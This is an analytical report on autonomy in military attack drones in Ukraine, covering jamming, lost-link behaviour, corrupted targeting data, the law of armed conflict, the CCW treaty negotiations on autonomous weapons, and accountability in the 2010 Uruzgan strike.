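In the queue example, a second operator helps much less when their review isn't independent. With 20-second reviews, the first operator let through six wrong targets an hour. A second operator who examined each approval from scratch, and also caught half the mistakes, would cut that to three. If the second operator instead saw the first one's approval and went along with it eight times out of ten, 5.4 wrong targets would still get through, because only the other two reviews in ten could catch anything. Two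 people who split the queue and spent 45 seconds on each review would let through only 2.4, for slightly more total work. That ranking depends on the invented catch rates, so a unit would have to measure its own before copying the arrangement.

A second person can also add work. In the last OFFSET shift, both commanders ran the swarm, dividing the town between them. One felt that this lowered the workload, but the other felt busier because of the extra talking and having to work out whose orders had caused an event near the boundary.

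## What happens to human control when links are jammed or data are false?

A second reviewer or a better display helps only while people can communicate with the drone and the information on their screens is roughly right. Jamming cuts off communication, while false data makes the information wrong, which people are slower to notice because their screens keep working.

### Why jamming moves decisions onto the drone

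A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link to send video and position reports to its operator and to receive steering commands. Some jammers drown out one or both directions with noise, and others block the satellite signals that many drones use to navigate. CSIS calls the radio link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share, since most crash or drift off course without it. Hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also break the link.

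An army that keeps losing drones this way can protect the link or build drones that need it less. The second option automates a task that a person used to do, and which task depends on where the link tends to fail. If it fails in the last few hundred metres, the drone only has to keep flying towards something the operator has already chosen. If it fails before the target comes into view, the operator has not chosen anything for the drone to follow. ISW cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who complained in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line and not near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. A drone that loses its link that early gets little help from guidance for the final approach and needs either a better link or software that finds a target by itself.

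Approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front line where drones make movement close to suicidal. Other assessments put the depth at 15 to 20 kilometres and growing. Carey writes that jamming "routinely" cuts links inside this zone.

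Public evidence shows only that drones "routinely" lose contact. Neither army publishes what share of flights lose contact or how far from the target this happens. The depth of the zone is a poor substitute for these figures because it measures how dangerous it is to move there, not how far the jamming reaches.

### From lock-on to impact

Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment and a former drone operator, told Business Insider that operators still choose the targets and that terminal guidance can finish the attack if the link fails. 24 Kanal summarised the report in August 2026. One drone that works this way, the Hornet, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the signal in a steep dive.

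Each drone in Operation Spider's Web reportedly had a pilot, but according to the same report, some lost their signal, continued along a programmed route and hit their assigned targets automatically.

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes the TFL-1 module, which guides a drone over its final 400 to 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. In the orchard strike, the link failed two kilometres out, so at the same speed the operator would have no contact for 72 seconds.

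An ambulance could turn onto the track beside the orchard in that time, and the operator would not see it. The operator also could not see whether the drone was still following the launcher. ISW describes footage from early 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. An operator needs a link to correct such an error, shift the aim a few metres away from the farmhouse, or cancel the attack. Without one, the drone's last pictures are also missing, so the brigade needs the scout to find out what the drone hit.

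However, if a drone loses its link and has no terminal guidance, nobody controls it, and it still comes down somewhere with a warhead on board. If the operator chose the target well and little has changed since, finishing the attack may be the safest outcome for the people in the farmhouse.

Automatic guidance spread quickly after a poor start. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer told ISW's source that the technology was still "raw". It worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones but had trouble with moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the first large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on mid-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, "Jack", a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, calls what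 exists now "task-level autonomy", by which he means automatic tracking, help with navigation and terminal guidance.

### How often do guided drones hit, and what?

The available hit rates come from officials, developers and analysts, not from published tests. In a 2024 Reuters report that The Christian Science Monitor carried, a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent, and that jamming was the main problem. The official predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 percent. A year later, developers claimed to have reached that rate, but frontline commanders reported mixed experiences, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025).

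Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Breaking Defense (2025) that, by her estimate, guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as ordinary ones. If guided drones hit 80 percent of the time, ordinary ones would then hit 20 to 27 percent of the time. That is below the official's range for most units and above the figure for the worst novices, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which pilots the software replaces. It also depends on the missions, and none of these sources compares guided and ordinary drones on the same missions.

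In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot, Mex, said that a 20-kilometre strike would have been impossible without the extra AI guidance. Reuters describes the target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank".

There is no public figure for how often drones attack the wrong target, and a drone that destroys a tractor its operator mistook for a launcher counts as a hit. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has published how often operators lock on to the wrong object, how often the software switches from the right object to another, or how often someone would have called off an attack if the link had held.

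Better guidance makes the first of these errors more likely to end in a strike on the wrong object. In a made-up example, operators mark the wrong object in 5 of every 100 attacks. At a hit rate of 40 percent, drones strike two of those five objects, and at 80 percent they strike four. With the higher hit rate, the unit could destroy as many real targets as before in half the attacks and still hit only two wrong objects. Better guidance therefore increases the number of mistaken strikes only if the unit keeps launching as many drones, which seems likely in a war where targets outnumber drones.

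### What may a drone do after losing contact?

Someone has to decide before launch how the drone will behave when the link fails. There are five basic choices, and a drone can switch between them during a flight.

| After losing contact, the drone | What people have decided | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | No attack without a link | The target escapes, and an armed drone flies back towards its crew |
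| Loiters | No attack until someone makes contact again | The battery runs down, so the drone needs another instruction for that moment |
| Aborts by landing or crashing | No attack | The unit loses the drone and may leave a live warhead on the ground |
| Continues to the approved target | An attack on this target, as it looked in the last picture | Nobody can respond to a change |
| Searches for a new target | An attack on some type of target, perhaps within an area | Nobody has chosen who or what the drone hits |

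If a drone returns, loiters or aborts when it loses its link, no attack happens without a person's current consent. But an enemy can then stop an attack by switching on a jammer, so a brigade under fire from the targeted launcher will be reluctant to choose these options. If the drone continues, it keeps the commander's choice of target, but the commander can no longer change it. If the drone searches for a target, it makes the selection itself and is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if a pilot flew it for the first twenty minutes.

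A sensible setting might have the drone return or abort if it loses its link before lock-on, and continue if it loses the link afterward. That would fit the Pentagon's rule that a weapon that can't finish as intended must break off or request more input, though a drone can't request input without a link.

A drone that "continues to the approved target" may follow the launcher's image, or it may fly to the coordinates where somebody last saw the launcher. The second method depends on navigation, and jamming may have blocked the satellite signals too. A drone can estimate its position from its own motion, but the error grows as it flies. If the error were 2 percent of the distance, it would reach 200 metres after ten kilometres, which is more than the 150 metres between the launcher and the farmhouse. Some Ukrainian firms address this with a downward-looking camera that matches the ground to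 stored images, as Axe describes in Trench Art. Carey would let a drone act alone only where its possible error is small enough for the surroundings.

The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 falls between continuing and searching. According to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone never reached them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the explosion to the drone's failure to get around a nearby building. So the three people died because of a steering error, which even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented. The drone was one of about six flying together, and Meduza reports that none of them was transmitting a radio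 signal. A pilot with live video might have steered away from the building, though the operators had chosen to send the drone to a civilian site.

Drones in Ukraine may already have searched for targets with no link at all. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, said that a 2024 trial sent drones to the front in a "Terminator mode" with no connection and no video. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." His company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. The claim is hard to check because the drones sent back no pictures of the people they hit.

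An attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 may be the clearest example of what happens when drones search for targets in a city. Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally looks for a target until its fuel runs out, but NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that Russia used a different procedure that day. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine had covered Kyiv with two electronic defences, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control, so the drones were attacking "at random" on autonomous guidance, as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The attack killed at least nine people and damaged apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy.

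Beskrestnov inferred the cause from the scattered pattern of strikes, which doesn't show what the software was programmed to find. He was also arguing that Ukraine needs more imported missiles, because jamming can't bring a Shahed down. If he is right, the jamming threw off Russia's aim but didn't stop the drones, which harmed people elsewhere in the city.

Kramer reports that some experts defend weapons that use their own sensors, arguing that these at least select a target before striking, whereas unguided bombs and ordinary shells cannot detect what they will hit. The comparison is fair if the brigade would otherwise shell the whole orchard, but weaker if it could have sent a piloted drone.

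### Links that survive

The equipment now in use suggests that Carey goes too far in declaring the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". Fibre-optic drones unroll a thin cable behind them that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard has risen from about a fifth to 70 percent, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russia has expanded its use of a fibre-optic version of the Molniya. ISW noted in 2025 that both sides, disappointed by recognition software, had turned to cables because they were simple and could be mass-produced.

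Both armies responded to jamming partly by controlling drones through a cable, which keeps a person in control until impact, so jamming does not inevitably lead to autonomy. The cable limits how far a drone can fly, and it can snag or break. It also keeps pilots fairly close to the front, where they have become prime targets, and protecting them is one of the better arguments for autonomy.

Satellite links remove that danger for some missions. Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment can fly its heavy Zozulia attack drones from a control room anywhere in the country, according to Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*. But satellite links can fail for reasons other than jamming. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked unauthorised Russian terminals in February 2026. In October, Starlink disruptions were threatening Ukraine's progress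 in intercepting jet-powered drones, according to *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (Euronews, 2026).

Russia replaced Starlink with mesh networks, in which each radio passes the signal to the next by whatever route is available. In late September 2026 it released footage of a drone hitting a Kyiv business centre under live control despite the city's jamming. In *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Moroziuk (2026) reports Beskrestnov's explanation that a second drone, circling nearly three kilometres up, relayed the signal and filmed the strike. Two months later, Beskrestnov said radio control over Kyiv was blocked. A force that plans its oversight around one kind of link may have to change the plan within weeks.

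The business centre strike also shows that a working link can't guarantee that a building will be spared. The drone hit an office block even though the operator could see the building, steer and turn away.

Carey accepts that cables work and that quieter settings still allow deliberate approval. But he objects that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all", because a person who approves machine-made targets in seconds is only signing off on the machine's judgement. That is a good argument against hurried approvals, but it doesn't apply to a cabled drone whose pilot has time to wait. The brigade could reserve cabled drones for targets near houses and use automatic guidance where no civilians live.

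### When the shared picture is false

Operators usually notice a jammed link because the video breaks up or disappears, but false data can leave everything looking normal. Burak Oktenli's article for the Lieber Institute describes an adversary who gradually distorts a swarm's data about its surroundings over several weeks. The drones, the command software and the supervisors would then all rely on the same false information.

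The orchard strike shows how one false input could raise the score a commander sees. The orchestration layer had matched the warm shape to a radio signal from an hour earlier. Suppose the image alone gave a 0.60 probability of a launcher, or odds of 3 to 2, and such a signal is 4.5 times as likely when a launcher is present as when it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 gives 6.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.87, the score the commander saw. If the signal report was false, the match gave no evidence of a launcher, and the score should have stayed at 0.60.

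The analyst might check the label against the map, but the map contains the same false report. A second drone that uses the map would also agree with the label, so voting among drones does not catch errors they share. Oktenli notes that in a group that follows a leader, every follower inherits the leader's error.

The log would look perfect, listing the image score, the matched signal, the combined figure, the commander's approval and the time of each step. Anyone who repeated the calculation would get 0.87 again. In Oktenli's account, a good log can record when sensors disagreed, what drove a conclusion and whether the software's assessment fluctuated before settling, but it can't establish that the sensor data were true. He therefore treats the integrity of the inputs as a duty separate from keeping the records, and one that people forget more easily.

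A drone can also record its own position wrongly. If false navigation signals shift its position estimate by 300 metres, its log may show the whole flight inside the box around the orchard when part of it was outside.

Oktenli presents slow corruption of data as plausible in a long war but cites no confirmed case. The Glaz/Groza hack showed that outsiders can alter a shared picture, and a subtler change might never be discovered, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

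Data can also mislead when no enemy has tampered with it. The radio signal in the orchard might have come from a real launcher that left forty minutes before the scout arrived. Richard Moyes, who leads Article 36, argues in Oktenli's article that human decisions stop being meaningful if people don't know where their information came from or how current it is.

### What protects the inputs?

Independent sensors are meant to keep one false report from causing an attack on its own. Two screens that show the same radio intercept count as one source, but a new look at the orchard from another angle would test the intercept. A drone can check its navigation in the same way, by comparing its satellite position with its motion sensors and the ground below.

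Provenance records let people trace data back to its origin. Delta's map entries already allow some of this tracing, and digital signatures can also prove who sent an entry and that nobody altered it later. Signatures can't prove that the sender was right, and an honest observer who mistakes a decoy for a launcher will sign a false report. Oktenli wants records to cover the stage before a report is signed as well. If the brigade kept the original radio recording along with the match, an investigator could examine the evidence as well as the software's summary of it.

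A check from outside the system is useful too. After each strike, the scout's pictures may show whether the object was a launcher, a wreck or a dummy. If the share of wrecks and dummies rises over a month, the network's data about targets may be wrong even though every log is in order.

Safe defaults limit the harm when these checks fail or disagree. Carey proposes that a drone should switch to its most restrictive mode when its permission expires or it crosses a preset boundary. The brigade could apply the same default when the drone's position estimates conflict or the report behind a target is too old. These defaults share the drawback that makes commanders dislike "return" as a response to jamming. An enemy who can make the sensors disagree can send the drones home, and the launcher keeps firing. A commander who has lost several attacks this way will want to loosen the settings, even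 though there is good reason to suspect the data.

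## What does international law require of the people involved?

A commander who loosens a drone's settings after losing several attacks to jamming must still follow the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Türkiye never joined it, but its core rules also bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding. The treaty doesn't mention drones or software, so the legal adviser at the river crossing must apply its general rules to the orchard.

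### Three rules for an attack

Distinction means attackers may target only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature. If the two trucks beside it are civilian, they qualify only through their use, such as carrying its rockets. The farmhouse doesn't qualify unless soldiers are using it.

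Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians.

No treaty sets a minimum confidence score, so the launcher's score of 0.87 doesn't settle whether the brigade has verified the target. If the scout could take another picture in two minutes and the suspected launcher isn't about to fire, a commander who attacks without the picture may breach the duty to verify, even if the target turns out to be a launcher.

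The rules on proportionality and precautions can give different answers. In an invented example, a commander wants to stop a launcher that is shelling a crossing, and there is an even chance that four people are in a farmhouse. If they are there, each would have a 0.1 probability of being killed by howitzer fire, or 0.01 by attack drones. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the howitzers and 0.02 for the drones. The commander might reasonably find neither figure excessive for stopping the launcher, but the duty to take precautions to minimise harm still favours the drones, unless the launcher will fire within the nine minutes they need. Software can estimate the harm, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan, and lawyers have not agreed how much harm a given advantage justifies.

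Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The operator could do this until jamming cut the link two kilometres from the target. Losing that ability doesn't in itself make the attack unlawful, just as firing a howitzer isn't unlawful merely because the shell can't be recalled. But a brigade that expects jamming has to consider before launch whether the attack would still be acceptable if nobody could stop it.

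### How long does a judgement last?

People can make all of these judgements before launch, but some depend on facts that may change before impact.

| Question | What people can settle before launch | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the launcher a lawful target? | Yes, by its nature | It drives off and another vehicle parks in its place |
| Are the trucks lawful targets? | Only if they serve the launcher | The drivers unload the rockets and go home |
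| Would the harm be excessive? | An estimate, from who is nearby | A family returns to the farmhouse |
| What would the attack achieve? | It would protect the crossing | The brigade calls off the crossing |

The risk that circumstances change grows with the delay. Suppose families return to houses like this one at random, on average once every ten hours. In the 72 seconds between losing the link and impact, the chance that a family returns is about 0.2 percent. If the commander approves attacks on any launcher in the orchard for the next hour, and a drone strikes at the end of that hour, the chance is nearly 10 percent. A judgement about the farmhouse that was sound for the first attack may be out of date by the second.

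The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a similar point about targets in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change its status. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Under that rule, the brigade could let drones search the orchard for launchers but not for civilian trucks that might be carrying rockets.

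### Does a person have to control each attack?

Governments agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what it requires of the people who use them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the recent treaty talks, asked delegates whether compliance always needs direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgement earlier (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

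The case for human control of each attack begins with the law, which places duties on people. Additional Protocol I addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine can't owe a duty. A person must therefore weigh each attack's harm to civilians against its advantage. Under an hour-long standing order, the commander may never learn that a particular launcher exists, let alone that it is parked beside an occupied house. If software finds the launcher and strikes it, nobody has made the comparison the law requires. The duty to cancel an attack would also mean little if armed forces could avoid it by building weapons that nobody can call off.

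The argument against a legal duty for a person to approve each engagement is that the treaty contains no such rule. The law regulates whom attackers may target and how much care they take, and armies have long used lawful weapons without seeing what they hit. A day's study of the orchard may also be worth more than an eight-second approval. If software distinguished launchers from lorries better than tired operators do, requiring a person's approval could also lead to civilian deaths. Russia told a September 2026 meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages for civilian protection, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparations for that conference. Russia offered no evidence for this, and the strikes on Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv count against it.

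Much of the dispute is about what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but doesn't specify where one ends and the next begins. If sending ten drones over an orchard for an hour is a single attack, one careful judgement beforehand might cover it, but if each drone's strike is a separate attack, somebody arguably has to judge each one.

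The second view fits the treaty's wording better, because its drafters could have required a person's approval and didn't. But commanders can judge in advance only what they can reasonably foresee, so the law still limits the area, period and number of strikes that one approval can cover. That period might be hours for an empty stretch of riverbank and no time at all for a town.

The ICRC's campaign suggests that existing law does not require control over each attack. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". The ICRC would prohibit only unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

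The ban on targeting people is the most important addition. The proposal covers any weapon that a person's presence triggers or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire them. A drone that targets launchers would still be legal, even though its warhead would probably kill the crew and its software wouldn't have to detect whether they were surrendering.

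### Why is a network hard to review?

Government lawyers have to decide whether a weapon is lawful long before it is used in an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this weapons review itself and doesn't have to publish the result.

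The legal review of a howitzer is fairly simple because soldiers fire the same gun that passed the review. A drone network, however, may change every week. Developers retrain the recognition software, a unit buys a drone with a larger warhead, or somebody connects a feed of acoustic data that raises the scores of certain targets. A brigade may therefore use a combination that no lawyer has examined, even if every part of it passed a review.

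To be 95 percent confident that software mislabels fewer than 1 percent of lorries, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If an update could affect any label, the old result is weak evidence for the new version, and testers have to start again. With an update every two weeks, they would need about 7,800 error-free trials a year to cover one kind of mistake in one set of conditions.

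Reviewers need a rule for which changes matter. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty talks, called for a new review when a modification significantly changes a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets. A retrained recognition model or the larger warhead would qualify, but a clearer map display probably would not. A unit could easily miss the acoustic feed, because it looks like an improvement to the map rather than a change to a weapon. Small updates could also each fall below the threshold but together produce a different system.

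In September 2026, the experts dropped the provision on reviewing modified systems from their final report. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree when and how states should conduct these reviews, and Ireland called the provision's removal disappointing. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, but they have no agreed test for when an updated network counts as a new weapon.

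### From guiding principles to a weaker draft

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. After three informal meetings of experts, they agreed in 2016 to set up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they aren't binding and don't specify how much control a person must have.

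In 2023 the members asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). In den Bosch turned states' proposals into a draft and revised it over three years. The December 2025 version required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It required states to limit the types of target, and the duration, area and number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. They also had to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without a person, and that someone could switch it off in time or it would disable itself.

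In the orchard case, those limits would have required the commander to qualify "any launcher" in the standing order with a boundary, an end time and a maximum number of strikes. The self-disabling option would also have dealt with a lost link, when nobody can switch the drone off by radio.

The peace organisation WILPF reported that the number of states backing treaty negotiations based on the draft rose from more than 40 at the start of the group's March 2026 session to more than 70 by the end. At the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the chair's latest draft or a stronger one and warned that anything less would undo their progress.

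The group adopted a weaker report on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had made far-reaching changes at the last minute. Brazil said the losses included the requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability, and the prohibition on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit. Norway regretted losing a requirement for a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission and targets. The report does affirm that people must exercise control and judgement, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It also contains the first definition of these weapons that the whole group has accepted. The ICRC welcomed those points but said the report mostly recalled general rules, without the practical guidance that developers and users need.

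### What did the Review Conference decide?

The CCW's 128 members did not agree to negotiate a treaty at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

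*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the mandate over a week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and removed the second.

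Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but in his detailed account of that night he describes specific objections only from Russia. JURIST reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, so it had little reason to push for the stronger wording.

The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are defensible. States now have a common definition and an instruction to draft a text, neither of which they had in 2023. However, no new CCW rule is likely to bind anyone before 2029, and Russia or the United States can still veto one then.

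The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions on these weapons by majority vote, but they don't bind states. According to the ICRC, 164 states supported a 2023 resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors on the urgency of the problem. A later resolution led to consultations outside the CCW. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had called for a treaty by 2026 and renewed their appeal in August of that year. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes their warning that "the risks have intensified".

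### Where do states stand?

Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It supports further talks within the CCW, where it has a veto. The United States wants the experts to spell out how existing law applies to these weapons and states to exchange information voluntarily about how they follow it. Such an exchange could be useful, since armed forces rarely explain how they review weapons or train the people who use them. But a state that does these things badly could decline to take part.

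China's position is less clear. In September it supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone, without saying whether the rules should be binding. A Chinese working paper from 2022 described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of any human intervention, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to extend their own abilities by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a ban would cover almost nothing that an army wants to buy. It might not cover an attack drone whose battery runs out within an hour, for example, because the drone would eventually stop.

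Ukraine did not speak in the September debate. It has reasons to favour either side, because Russian drones that choose their own targets kill its civilians, while its own forces need drones that keep working when jammed.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty, so the count doesn't show that all 98 would sign one.

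Singapore said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out, which is the main practical objection to moving ahead without the military powers. Løvold draws the opposite conclusion from the November result and wants supporters to pursue a treaty elsewhere. Most states did this for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and those treaties bound their members without Russia or the United States taking part. A similar treaty on drones would set a standard for its members' own networks, but it would do little for the people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia unless Russia joined.

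### Would the rules reach the command software?

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology. Working together, the parts had to be able to find, choose and attack a target with no operator stepping in to carry out those tasks. This wording could cover more than the drone, since a targeting program and the simple drone it directs seem to fit it together.

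According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair understood the revised definition to depend on a system's capability rather than its intended purpose. On this reading, the definition covers a weapon that picks objects from a category, such as rocket launchers. It treats a specific group of targets, such as one identified formation, differently if the people planning the attack chose that group themselves. As under the Pentagon's directive, the orchard drones would therefore probably be covered only when they work under the standing order.

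This definition, like the one CSIS proposed, might still cover a network with an approval step if an administrator can switch that step off. States have described the definition as provisional, so those that want to avoid this result will have a chance to change the text. Türkiye has already stated on record that it doesn't accept the report as a step towards a treaty. It also said that the references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control over a weapon.

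Decision support systems remain outside the definition of autonomous weapons. As the Israeli officers described it, Lavender proposed names and people carried out the attacks, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, does cover such software. The ICRC cited the Hague summit as evidence of political interest in taking action. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

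The older rules still apply to a commander who approves a strike on a launcher after eight seconds. The commander has decided to attack, and so must do everything feasible to verify the target. If the launcher was about to fire, eight seconds may have been all that was feasible. If the queue was long because headquarters had assigned one officer to review 120 proposals an hour, headquarters partly caused the shortage of time, and a lawyer could fairly ask why it had not assigned a second officer.

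## Who is accountable when a networked drone strike goes wrong?

Suppose a commander approved a strike on a supposed launcher after eight seconds, but the target was a crane lorry and the strike killed its driver. The state might owe the driver's family an explanation and compensation. The army might reprimand the commander, or the staff at headquarters who left one officer to review 120 proposals an hour. A criminal conviction is unlikely, because nobody meant to attack a civilian.

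Armed forces had trouble assigning responsibility for strikes that went wrong before drones could choose targets. American strikes in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021 killed civilians even though people controlled the aircraft and approved the attacks. Investigations of both strikes show how responsibility is spread across a drone network.

### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported at least 15 deaths.

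The Army captain who ordered the attack could not see the vehicles. He was seven miles away with a special forces team and relied on reports from a Predator drone's crew in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) reports that the crew of an AC-130 gunship and video screeners in Florida also tracked the vehicles, which the military watched for more than four hours.

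In the Florida cell described in HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst watched the video while another typed up conclusions, and two screeners sent these by chat to the drone crew's mission coordinator. The chief screener was a civilian who worked for the defence contractor SAIC. The coordinator read the messages to the pilot, the pilot radioed the special forces team's air controller, and the controller told the captain. Anything the analysts noticed therefore passed through four people before it reached the captain, who had to decide.

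Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which draws on the investigation's files, traces how one message changed along this route. At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later, two children. The drone's camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot then told the air controller about "two possible children" and a "possible rifle". He later explained that the crew said "possible" when they weren't sure of something the screeners had reported.

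At 5:41 the pilot reported possible human shields without consulting the screeners. He thought he had seen someone thrown into the back of a truck. A minute earlier, the screeners had described a man helping a child into a different vehicle.

The captain's request for helicopters changed too. He asked for them as a precaution, using a special forces label for an expected fight. The label dropped out as the request moved between headquarters, and the helicopter crews took off believing the troops were already in a fight.

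Staff at a special forces command post in Kandahar had the drone's video on a giant screen and could have questioned all of this. But the duty officer had held the job for three weeks and didn't call a military lawyer, the senior officers were asleep, and the log has no entries for two hours after 5:36.

The Predator never fired, and the helicopters stopped firing when a crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present. Two command posts then waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties, although they had orders to report them immediately.

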